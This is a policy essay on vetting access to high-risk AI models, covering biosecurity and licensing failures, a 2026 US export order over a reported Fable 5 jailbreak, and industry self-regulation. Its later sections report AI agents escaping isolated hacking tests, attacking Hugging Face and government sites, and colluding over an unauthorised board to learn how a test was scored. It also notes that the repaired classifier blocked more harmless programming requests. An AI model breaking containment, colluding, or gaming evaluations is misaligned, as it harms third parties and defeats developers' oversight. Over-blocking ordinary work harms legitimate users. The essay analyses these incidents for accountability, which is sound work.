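In this test, someone who lied to get Defense Access would still have had most attacks cut short, though 4 successes in 50 is too many to ignore if the attacker can keep trying. Someone who lied to get Red Team Access would not have been stopped at all. Anthropic still blocks some actions in that tier, such as deploying ransomware, but otherwise it relies on vetting people well and noticing misuse afterwards. The test didn't measure how often Defense Access interrupts honest work, or how well the vetting works, because nobody tried to get a false application approved.

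#### Biology

OpenAI runs a similar programme for the life sciences. Vetted organisations can use its main models for legitimate biological research after they supply information about themselves and their intended uses. OpenAI says this information helps it tell credible users from those without a scientific need. It offers a more specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, to eligible organisations. It also sponsors access for trusted developers who build defences against biological threats.

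The purpose of biological work is harder to confirm in one respect. A reviewer can call a company to check that it authorised an attack on its own network, but nobody can give that kind of permission for an experiment that makes a virus spread more easily, because it puts everyone at risk. The reviewer can instead ask whether the laboratory's own safety committee approved the work and whether the laboratory holds the registration it needs for the pathogen.

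### Why most refusals can be mistakes

Vetting can go wrong by clearing someone who should have been refused (false acceptance) or refusing someone who should have been cleared (false rejection). When malicious applicants are rare, even an accurate check will produce far more false rejections than correct rejections.

As a made-up example, suppose 100,000 people apply and 100 of them are malicious. The check catches 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 2% of the others. It stops 95 malicious applicants and misses 5, but it also refuses 1,998 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 95 of the 2,093 refusals, or about 4.5%, are correct. A company that treated every refusal as proof of bad intent, and passed the names to the police or to other companies, would be wrong about 95% of the time.

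A second check of the people it refused would help most of them. If this check is just as accurate and its errors are independent of the first one's, the results are:

| | Honest | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 99,900 | 100 |
| Cleared by the first check | 97,902 | 5 |
| Cleared by the second check | 1,958 | 5 |
| Refused by both | 40 | 90 |

About 69% of the final refusals are now correct, but the number of malicious people with access has doubled from about five to about ten. That trade-off may be acceptable for a model that analyses malware, since the other safeguards would still hinder most attacks, but it would be terrible for a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

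For a capability that dangerous, the company could instead apply the second check to everyone who passed the first. That would stop nearly all of the five malicious people who got through, but the company would also refuse another 1,958 honest ones. Checking everyone twice is far more practical for a small top tier than for the general programme, because fewer people apply and the company can spend days on each.

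The second check should be independent of the first, so it should use other evidence, such as a call to a client or an interview with a specialist. If both reviewers read the same documents, a good forgery will fool both, and an honest researcher from a country with poor records will fail twice.

### Who should decide

The companies currently make most of these decisions themselves. They know what their models can do, hold the logs, and can answer within days. But they also earn money from the customers they approve, and may have to judge applicants who compete with them. Refused applicants have little recourse. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets people reapply after seven days.

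When companies vet applicants separately, a malicious applicant also gets several chances. If four companies each catch 95% of such applicants, and their errors are independent, someone who tries all four has about a 19% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 0.19). The companies could share the names of people they refuse, but as the invented example shows, most of those people would probably be honest.

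A government can search criminal and intelligence records, prosecute people who lie on an application, and give those it refuses a right of appeal. These are good reasons to involve it in the highest tiers, but it may also decide on grounds that have little to do with the applicant. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026) reports that President Trump barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models in June 2026, and that Anthropic complied by taking both offline. Later that month, OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at Trump's request. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said that hardly anyone in his industry saw a factual basis for the action against Anthropic. He had reviewed research on one of the two models and found no risk that other public models didn't also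 pose. A ban on foreigners is easy to state, but it excludes the Lisbon firm while American criminals remain eligible.

An international body would be fairer to applicants outside the United States. A Brazilian organisation that wants Specialized Access to test Brazil's power grid must now go through a review in which the US government takes part. Brazil might reasonably object to telling the US government which parts of its grid it is worried about. But no such international body exists. A new one would depend on governments for criminal records, and a government could vouch for its own spies. Decisions would probably also take longer than a security team under attack can wait.

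A workable compromise could follow the model of FATF, which sets standards but doesn't vet bank customers itself. Its members examine each other's compliance, and it publishes the names of countries that fall short. National regulators supervise the banks, which check their customers. For AI, companies could vet applicants for the lower tiers under common rules, and applicants could appeal to someone outside the company. For the top tier, a national authority could search its records and answer only yes or no, much as the FBI does when it clears a scientist to work with anthrax. Countries would find it hardest to agree on how to treat government hackers, since most large states have them and regard their own as legitimate.

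## How vetting fails in both directions

Investigators look for false acceptances after an attack, and auditors sometimes test for them with invented applicants. Hardly anyone tests for false rejections, so most of what we know about them comes from court cases and news reports.

### Clearing the wrong people

#### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement whose leader preached that the world was about to end. In June 1994, its members released sarin in Matsumoto and killed eight people. In March 1995, they released it on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 and injuring thousands.

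The movement bought most of what it needed from ordinary suppliers. It owned legitimate businesses and set up companies to place its orders, as Richard Danzig and colleagues describe in a 2011 study that draws on interviews with imprisoned members. A supplier that asked who the customer was would have found a registered company, and would have had to ask who owned it and why such a business needed so much of a chemical to learn more. Japan had no law specifically against making sarin until after the subway attack.

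The police had warnings. Villagers near Aum's compound complained of fumes in July 1994, and analysts later found traces of sarin by-products in the soil. But the police were wary of acting against a legally recognised religion, and Aum attacked two days before a planned police raid.

Each seller saw only its own orders, and nobody combined them with the fumes and the soil samples in time. An AI company reviewing an application is in much the same position. An authority could collect reports of odd requests from every supplier, but it would then hold files on many innocent customers.

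#### Three tests of radioactive-source licensing

Hospitals and construction companies use sealed radioactive sources, which a terrorist could combine with explosives to make a dirty bomb. In the United States, buyers need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state that has taken over its role. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has published the results of three covert tests of this system.

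| Report | What the GAO tried | Result | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Two invented companies applied for licences, one from the NRC and one from a state | The NRC issued a licence within 28 days. The GAO withdrew the other application when the state said it would visit | Regulators began to visit or meet unfamiliar applicants |
| 2016 | Three invented companies applied | Regulators refused two. One state issued a licence, and two sellers each agreed to supply the full amount it allowed | The NRC reviewed its guidance and its rules for smaller sources |
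| 2022 | The GAO showed sellers forged licences without applying to any regulator | Two sellers accepted them and shipped the material, which the GAO turned away on delivery | The GAO urged the NRC to make sellers confirm every such licence. The NRC was already working on a rule |

The visits helped, since regulators turned away two of the three companies in the second test. But the visits could not stop a buyer who avoided the regulator. By then, sellers had to confirm licences for the largest sources with the issuer. The rule did not cover the smaller sources in the GAO's tests, even though a buyer could collect several of them.

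These few attempts show that the checks can fail, but not how often. The main lesson for AI is that a supplier should never accept a certificate from the applicant when it can ask the issuer. If a national authority cleared users for the most dangerous models, an AI company would need a direct way to confirm each clearance and to learn when the authority had withdrawn it.

#### Made-to-order DNA

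Biologists can order DNA from companies that build it to a given sequence. Many of these companies check orders against the sequences of dangerous germs and ask questions about suspicious ones. In a test published in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers, with the FBI's approval. They disguised the orders in simple ways and placed them for an organisation that did no laboratory work. Thirty-six providers filled the order.

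The fragments were legal to buy, and turning them into a virus would take a lot of skill. The people who ordered them were also real scientists, so the test may exaggerate how easily a terrorist could get an order filled. Still, a provider that looked into the customer should at least have asked why an organisation without a laboratory wanted DNA.

The US government has published screening guidance since 2010, but companies don't have to follow it. In 2024, the White House decided that researchers with federal funding must buy only from providers that screen their orders and customers. President Trump ordered a replacement for that policy in May 2025, and the 90-day deadline passed without one. Britain's guidance, from October 2024, is voluntary too.

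Even a diligent screener depends on software to recognise threats. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the redesigned toxins most likely to work.

Voluntary screening also lets a customer go to a less careful provider after a careful one refuses them, just as a malicious applicant can try several AI companies in turn.

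#### Bruce Ivins

In autumn 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and two US senators, killing five people and infecting 17 others. The FBI eventually attributed the letters to Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's laboratory in Fort Detrick, Maryland, for about two decades. He had also helped the FBI examine the spores. He killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, and the FBI closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

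No jury heard the evidence against Ivins. A National Academy of Sciences committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish that the spores came from a flask in his care, and some of his colleagues still doubt his guilt. The FBI had also spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, who was innocent. The government settled his lawsuit in 2008 for about $5.8 million.

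If the FBI was right about Ivins, clearing him was the most serious false acceptance in the history of American biological research. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts concluded in 2011 that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from a clearance, and that the Army had enough information to ask about it. The panel knew whom the FBI had blamed, which makes warning signs easier to see. Acting on such signs also has a drawback, because some scientists who need help will avoid getting it if they can lose their jobs for seeing a psychiatrist.

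### Refusing or punishing the wrong people

#### Thomas Butler and Steven Kurtz

Thomas Butler studied plague at Texas Tech University. In January 2003, he reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing, and dozens of FBI agents arrived. Butler signed a statement that he had destroyed the vials by accident, then withdrew it and said the agents had pressed him into signing. Prosecutors brought 69 charges, many of them unrelated to the vials.

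A jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI and of most of the smuggling charges but convicted him on 47 counts. Forty-four concerned payments from drug companies that he had kept from his university, and three concerned a parcel of plague samples he had sent to Tanzania without the required permit. The judge sentenced him to two years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2005.

Butler did break rules, but nobody showed that he meant to harm anyone, and the case began because he reported a problem. The presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine warned the attorney general that the case could discourage scientists from working on dangerous germs. Scientists might also learn from it to keep quiet about a missing vial, which would be worse. An AI agreement will also depend on people reporting their own accidents.

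Steven Kurtz's case is clearer. He was an art professor in Buffalo, New York, who used harmless bacteria in exhibitions about biotechnology. When his wife died of heart failure in May 2004, the emergency workers he had called noticed his laboratory equipment and alerted the authorities. Federal agents searched the house and found nothing dangerous. Prosecutors nonetheless charged him and Robert Ferrell, a geneticist who had helped him get the bacteria, with mail and wire fraud over a $256 purchase. Ferrell, who was ill, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and paid a $500 fine. A judge dismissed the case against Kurtz in April 2008.

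#### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted partners. The public got Fable 5, in which smaller AI systems called classifiers block hacking requests. Two days later, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had found a way around these safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted the administration.

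Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 5:21 that afternoon, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign destination or any "'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

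The order was aimed at foreigners, but it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company therefore shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. He cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited an export regulation that lets the department require a licence when goods might be diverted to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

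Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing in Mondaq (2026), identified two new steps in the order. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not already have had that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The November rule on chips in foreign data centres is easier to defend as an export control, because it requires a licence for the chips, which are physically exported.

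#### What each side argued

Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, later told Congress that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. He said the letter did not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). Another official told Axios that no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have happened if, instead of dismissing the problem, Anthropic had fixed it or paused access.

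Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that this turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones also found them, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code that exploited one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

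Anthropic had a lot of money at stake because it was preparing to go public. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The government has not published its evaluation, so outsiders can't weigh it against these tests. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about how serious the flaw was.

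The government still had some reason to act before it was certain. If the bypass had exposed the full abilities of Mythos, a few days of open access could have caused irreversible damage. That risk supports a short pause while both sides examine the evidence, but the reason for making the pause depend on a user's citizenship is less clear.

#### How the order ended

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. More than 100 American institutions could again use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Fable 5 remained restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved institutions "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported.

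He withdrew all the controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look actively for security problems and deal with them. The company had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The public got Fable back on 1 July, but Anthropic had reduced the risk of missing misuse partly by blocking more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

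#### Nationality as a stand-in for trustworthiness

A person's nationality does provide some evidence of risk. Governments can pressure their citizens, or relatives who still live at home, and an intelligence service may find it easier to recruit its own nationals. If the concern is Chinese military intelligence, a Chinese passport may be a reason for a second look.

The June order used this information badly, treating a Canadian nurse the same as a Russian intelligence officer. Anthropic was already keeping its models from users in adversary countries, according to Axios, so most of the people the order newly excluded were from allied or neutral countries, or lived in the United States. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* notes that several of Anthropic's leading staff, including co-founder Chris Olah, were born abroad, though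 Reuters could not determine their citizenship. A foreign spy with an American's account would have got past the rule as easily as an American criminal, and Anthropic's accusations about distillation through false accounts suggest that such accounts are not hard to get.

Nationality is also hard to check. Dean Ball, a former White House official, expected that users would have to prove their citizenship. That proof would not have been enough for businesses that build Anthropic's models into their own software. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig wrote in National Law Review (2026) that such a business might have to find every internal tool that sends requests to the models, then work out whether any foreign employee or contractor could use it.

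The way the government ended the restrictions is the best evidence against the test, because the foreign users had not become more trustworthy in those 18 days. On 26 June, the government approved institutions and let their foreign staff in, judging users by employer instead of nationality. Four days later, it relied on a repaired safeguard that applied to everyone.

#### The August failure at OpenAI

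Around 19 August 2026, security researchers whom OpenAI had already vetted lost access to Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of its trusted access programme. Several reported this in a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* (2026). Some had been using it for more than a month, while one had received it only the day before. They said they had no warning and had to start verification again on the website.

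OpenAI replied in the thread that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users" and that those users would need to verify again. Some who tried reported that the system rejected them. One wrote that three failed attempts had locked him out of the process. Another said that support staff had confirmed the technical issue but could neither restore his earlier approval nor change the new result. These are the users' own accounts, and people whose second verification went smoothly had little reason to post. OpenAI has not said how many users the issue affected.

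OpenAI apologised on its help page and called the loss of access its own error. It also said there that verification did "not support retries or appeals", and that affected users who reapplied might not regain access. By late November, OpenAI had begun letting some applicants try again.

It isn't clear which mistake OpenAI made. It wrote that it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process and removed access" from the affected accounts. The system may have wrongly dropped people who qualified, or it may have approved people without checking them properly, in which case some of the August removals corrected false acceptances. A user who had legitimately passed the checks had no way to find out which had happened.

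### Reducing false acceptance

The easiest improvement is to confirm an applicant's claims with someone the applicant does not control. A seller can check a licence with the regulator in minutes. A site visit takes an official a day or more, but it was part of the process that stopped two of the three invented companies in the GAO's second test. Such checks are hardest on honest newcomers. A two-person security firm may work from a spare room and have no client willing to talk to a stranger, and a researcher abroad may have no office that an inspector can easily reach.

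Approval can also come with limits, so that a mistaken approval does less damage. OpenAI continues to apply its usage policies and other safeguards to people it has cleared, and its newest models refuse Daybreak Blue users as often as anyone else. Impostors and real defenders in that tier therefore both gain little from their clearance when they use those models. In a germ laboratory, a rule that nobody may work alone with the most dangerous agents would make it harder for a cleared employee who turned criminal to misuse them, but the laboratory would have to pay a second person to attend late-night experiments.

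Neither measure catches someone who changes after being approved, so companies also need monitoring. OpenAI uses automated monitors to look for suspicious hacking activity. Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to study misuse, and admitted that this had hurt it with customers. A company with good monitoring can approve more people because it has a chance to notice its mistakes. But monitors raise false alarms too, and the people they flag need the same fair treatment as rejected applicants.

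### Reducing false rejection

A person who knows why they were refused can correct a mistake. Six days after the June order, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick a list of questions, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, who could restore access, and by what criteria. Any refused applicant could reasonably ask much the same questions.

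A company that tells a criminal which document gave him away also helps him prepare his next application. It can reduce this risk by naming only the general problem, such as identity or the stated purpose, and giving the details to an independent reviewer. Agreeing in advance on a scale for scoring jailbreaks would help with disputes about them. Anthropic has proposed scoring each one by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work an attacker must do and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. With an agreed scale, the government would have had to dispute that score or explain why it was acting anyway.

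Giving refused applicants reasons is of limited use unless someone can change the decision. An appeal needs a person who took no part in the refusal, can consider new evidence and has the power to reverse the decision. Rerunning the same automated check isn't enough, because it may repeat its mistake. Appeals take reviewers' time and add some risk, because dangerous applicants also get another chance. In the invented example of 100,000 applicants, a second check doubled the number of dangerous applicants who got through.

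People who lose access because of the company's error deserve a different rule. The company could restore their access while it investigates, unless their logs show signs of misuse. That would be too lenient for a model that could help start an epidemic, since the original approval might have been the mistake. It seems reasonable for Daybreak Blue, which removes few safeguards.

An appeal is of little use if it takes longer than the work it is meant to save. Anthropic had a large technical staff and daily contact with senior officials, but still needed 18 days to get the controls lifted. A small foreign company would probably have waited much longer.

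### Legal protection for good-faith research

Someone who tests a system without permission may be prosecuted or sued, even if they meant to make it safer. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes unauthorised access to computers, and for decades prosecutors could apply it to researchers as well as thieves.

In May 2022, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges under this law for good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must be testing for, investigating or correcting a flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and the results must mainly serve the security of the systems or their users. The department added that someone who finds a flaw in order to extort money from the owner is not acting in good faith, even if they call themselves a researcher.

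This policy only partly fits AI. A researcher who persuades a chatbot to give dangerous advice may not have accessed anything without authorisation, and the fault may not be a security flaw in the usual sense. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a framework to fill this gap. Companies that adopt it make promises to people who test their AI systems (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

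| | Justice Department, 2022 | HackerOne, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promise | Federal prosecutors | Companies that choose to adopt the framework |
| What research it covers | Good-faith work on computer security flaws | Good-faith testing of AI systems, including safety problems and unexpected behaviour |
| What it protects against | Federal charges under the hacking law | Legal action by the company, with the company's support if someone else brings a claim |
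| What it leaves open | Lawsuits, state charges and other federal laws | Prosecution, and legal action by companies that have not adopted it |

A researcher would ideally have protection against both prosecutors and companies, since neither can stop the other from taking legal action. Neither protection would have helped Kurtz, whom prosecutors charged with fraud, or exempted a foreign researcher from the June order, which relied on export law. The Wassenaar states had to write their own exemption for people who report flaws, and an AI agreement with criminal penalties would need one too.

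The leading AI companies have kept more control over outside testing. Johnson notes that OpenAI chooses members of its testing network through an application process. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic asks researchers to do no more than is needed to prove a flaw, and to coordinate with the company before publishing. Those conditions are sensible for a flaw that criminals could use right away. But if a company can also delay a report that embarrasses it, or choose only testers it likes, the public will learn less about its precautions. At the end of June, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme where researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5.

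Legal protection can also be abused, because a criminal caught breaking in can claim to be a researcher. The Justice Department's test limits this because it depends on what the person did. People have a good claim to protection if they stop after proving the flaw and report it promptly, but not if they copy the customer database and wait to be caught, whatever clearance they hold.

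## Judging recklessness by conduct, and agreements among companies

Vetting works best on people who have something to hide. A reckless developer is usually a well-known company with famous investors and a lawful plan to make money, so it can honestly pass a check of its identity, owners and purpose. An outsider has to judge whether it is reckless by what it does. Several accidents at AI companies in 2026 show how hard this is.

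### The legal test

Under the Model Penal Code, a 1962 template that many American states have drawn on for their criminal laws, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" and doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. Since 2003, English courts have asked whether the person knew of the risk and whether it was unreasonable to take it.

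A lawful business can meet this test. In 1942, a fire at the Cocoanut Grove nightclub in Boston killed 492 people, many of whom could not get out through locked or hidden exits. The owner, Barnett Welansky, was in hospital that night and did not mean to harm anyone. A court still upheld his manslaughter conviction because he controlled the club and had left it in that state. It also held that it was enough for a defendant to know facts that would alarm a reasonable person, which is a broader standard than the Model Penal Code's.

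Knowledge is harder to prove in a large company, where an engineer may know about a fault that the chief executive has never heard of. In 1987, an American appeals court treated the combined knowledge of a bank's employees as the bank's own, but other courts have been reluctant to follow it. Courts agree more readily that someone who deliberately avoids confirming a suspicion can't plead ignorance.

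An AI inspector could turn the test into four questions:

| Question | Where to look | Suggests recklessness | Suggests an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the developer know? | Test results, staff warnings, earlier incidents | Managers had read a warning about this kind of failure | Nobody in the field had seen it before |
| What precautions were available? | Competitors' practice, the cost of alternatives | It skipped a cheap and familiar precaution | The precaution didn't exist, or would have made the work pointless |
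| What did it do? | Logs, budgets, decisions to continue | It carried on after an alarm | It stopped when the alarm came |
| Did it report the failure? | Dates of discovery, notice to victims, publication | It hid the failure until someone else found it | It told the victims quickly and let outsiders investigate |

The second question helps decide whether a risk was justified. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of damage, and a separate network costing $2 million would cut that chance to 1%. The network would prevent $9 million of expected damage for $2 million, so a company that knows these figures and skips the network is taking an unjustified risk. Companies rarely have such figures, so an inspector would usually have to ask what careful competitors do. But a whole industry can be careless. In 1932, an American court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios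 even though few tugs had them.

Whether a company reports a failure can't make its earlier conduct reckless, because reporting comes after the harm. Reporting still belongs on the list because a company that hides a failure probably knew it had done something wrong, and because reports give others a chance to avoid the same failure.

### The incidents of 2026

In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation of July's Hugging Face break-in on the same day as OpenAI's report. It found that the roughly 700 attacking agents belonged to a group of about 1,200. The agents in this group should have been isolated from each other, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Robert Trager (2026) writes in a *Foreign Affairs* essay that the agents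 stole private information.

| Incident | Who was affected | How it became known | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 11–13 July: agents in a hacking test attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | Paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August |
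| OpenAI, summer: agents probed US government websites | The US government | OpenAI disclosed it in September | Announced a wider pause soon afterwards |
| OpenAI, 20 September: an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot | The chatbot's operator | OpenAI disclosed it within days | Stopped the run, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools |
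| Anthropic, from April: three models entered outside systems during misconfigured tests | Three organisations, plus 15 systems that ran a malicious software package | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | Halted outside hacking tests and paused riskier training for several weeks |

Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. By the end of that month, Meta also had incidents to account for, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trager adds Google and the Chinese company Tencent, and says that the agents of these and other companies have hacked their own developers, outside businesses and governments. A statement about so many companies can't establish whether any one of them was reckless. To judge that, we would need to know when each incident happened, who the victim was, what precautions the company took and what its managers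 knew.

#### Why the companies look reckless

A company that tests whether a model can hack has to expect the model to try, so an escape from the test is one of the easiest accidents to foresee. Security researchers have been isolating dangerous software for decades. OpenAI also failed to stop its agents while they exchanged tens of thousands of messages. It took OpenAI a week after the attack ended to work out that its own agents were responsible, and by then the victim had already announced the attack.

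Anthropic's problems went back to April, more than three months before it told the public. If it had noticed the first case and warned its competitors at once, OpenAI would have had time to check its own tests.

The later incidents are harder to excuse than the earlier ones. OpenAI may not have known in June that its agents could get out of a test and attack a third party, but it knew by August. A developer that has had one such failure and continues similar work without fixing the cause is disregarding a known risk.

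#### Why they look like accidents

The companies ran the hacking tests to find out how dangerous their models were, as a careful developer should before releasing a model. None of the incidents is known to have injured anyone. OpenAI may not have foreseen that hundreds of agents would organise a joint attack.

Both companies then took steps that required time and money. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate the July attack. In September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. A company indifferent to the risk would probably have released the model.

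On balance, the July attack and Anthropic's early cases look negligent rather than reckless. The precautions should have been better, but showing recklessness would still require evidence that managers knew they were weak and went ahead anyway, such as a staff warning from June. OpenAI's September incident comes closer to recklessness, though the company stopped the run and then paused much more than that run. There is too little public evidence to judge Google or Meta.

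Wiblin says in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, so a court may get to see the internal evidence. Members of an agreement could suspend a company's hacking tests until it repaired the fault, without waiting for the result of the lawsuit.

### How nuclear companies came to inspect each other

Nuclear power companies once failed to learn from each other's accidents. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. They recovered in time. Engineers at the manufacturer warned internally that the same mistake could do serious damage at another plant, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979, a similar valve stuck open there, the operators made a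 similar mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. One company's failure hurt every company in the industry. In December 1979, the companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other.

INPO's inspections work roughly like this:

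1. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other companies spends around two weeks at a plant and watches people work.
2. INPO grades the plant. It keeps the report from the public but shows it to the plant's managers.
3. At an annual meeting, the chief executives learn how their competitors' plants scored. An executive with a bad grade has to face colleagues whose business he is endangering.
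4. The industry's mutual insurer, which the power companies own together, requires INPO membership and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

INPO can also take its criticism past a plant's managers to the company's board. In 1987, federal regulators shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after operators were caught sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years. In early 1988, INPO's president sent a scathing assessment to the operating company's board, and the company's two top executives soon left.

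Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven a year at a typical American reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. INPO can't take all the credit, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules in the same years. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* is the main study of INPO, thought peer pressure worked partly because the regulator was in the background.

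#### How far this fits AI

Live Science argues that a disaster at one AI company could turn the public against all of them, as with nuclear power companies. But the power companies that founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had local monopolies, so they lost little by showing a visiting engineer how they ran a control room. An engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic could learn things worth billions of dollars. AI companies would probably have to rely on reviewers from outside the industry, who know less about the work.

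The insurance half of the model may transfer more easily. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for AI companies that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. A careless member would cost the others money, so they would have a reason to check on it. Mutual insurance suits break-ins and outages better than an engineered epidemic, which could cost more than all the members own together.

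### Responsible Care: promises without penalties

The chemical industry tried a gentler kind of agreement. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988, the American chemical manufacturers' association adopted the Responsible Care programme, whose members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealing with neighbours. At first, nobody from outside checked whether they did, and the association did not expel members that fell short.

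Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government, weighted each chemical by how harmful it was, and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same industry. They followed chemical companies from 1987 to 1996 to see whether members improved faster than non-members.

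King and Lenox found that companies that joined the programme were dirtier than average to begin with, and then improved more slowly than companies outside it. This is probably because a careless company could join, benefit from the programme's reputation and change little. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so the companies that joined might have improved slowly anyway.

Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran, however, found in 2013 that Responsible Care cut accidents at members' plants by more than half. This can be consistent with King and Lenox's result, because an explosion damages the company's own factory, while pollution mostly harms other people. Self-regulation may therefore work best where a failure hurts the company that causes it. The association later made outside certification compulsory.

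### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard describes its four layers:

- **Controls:** The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and makes sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
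- **Internal team:** A team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
- **Outside auditor:** An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- **Board committee:** Independent directors receive reports from both and oversee the repairs.

The rule on unintended hacking directly addresses the summer's incidents, and the other layers are sensible. The internal team, for example, resembles the audit function that Ferentinos, Lee and colleagues (2025) had already worked out in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the Accord in many ways a good step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves questions open.

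#### What the companies promised

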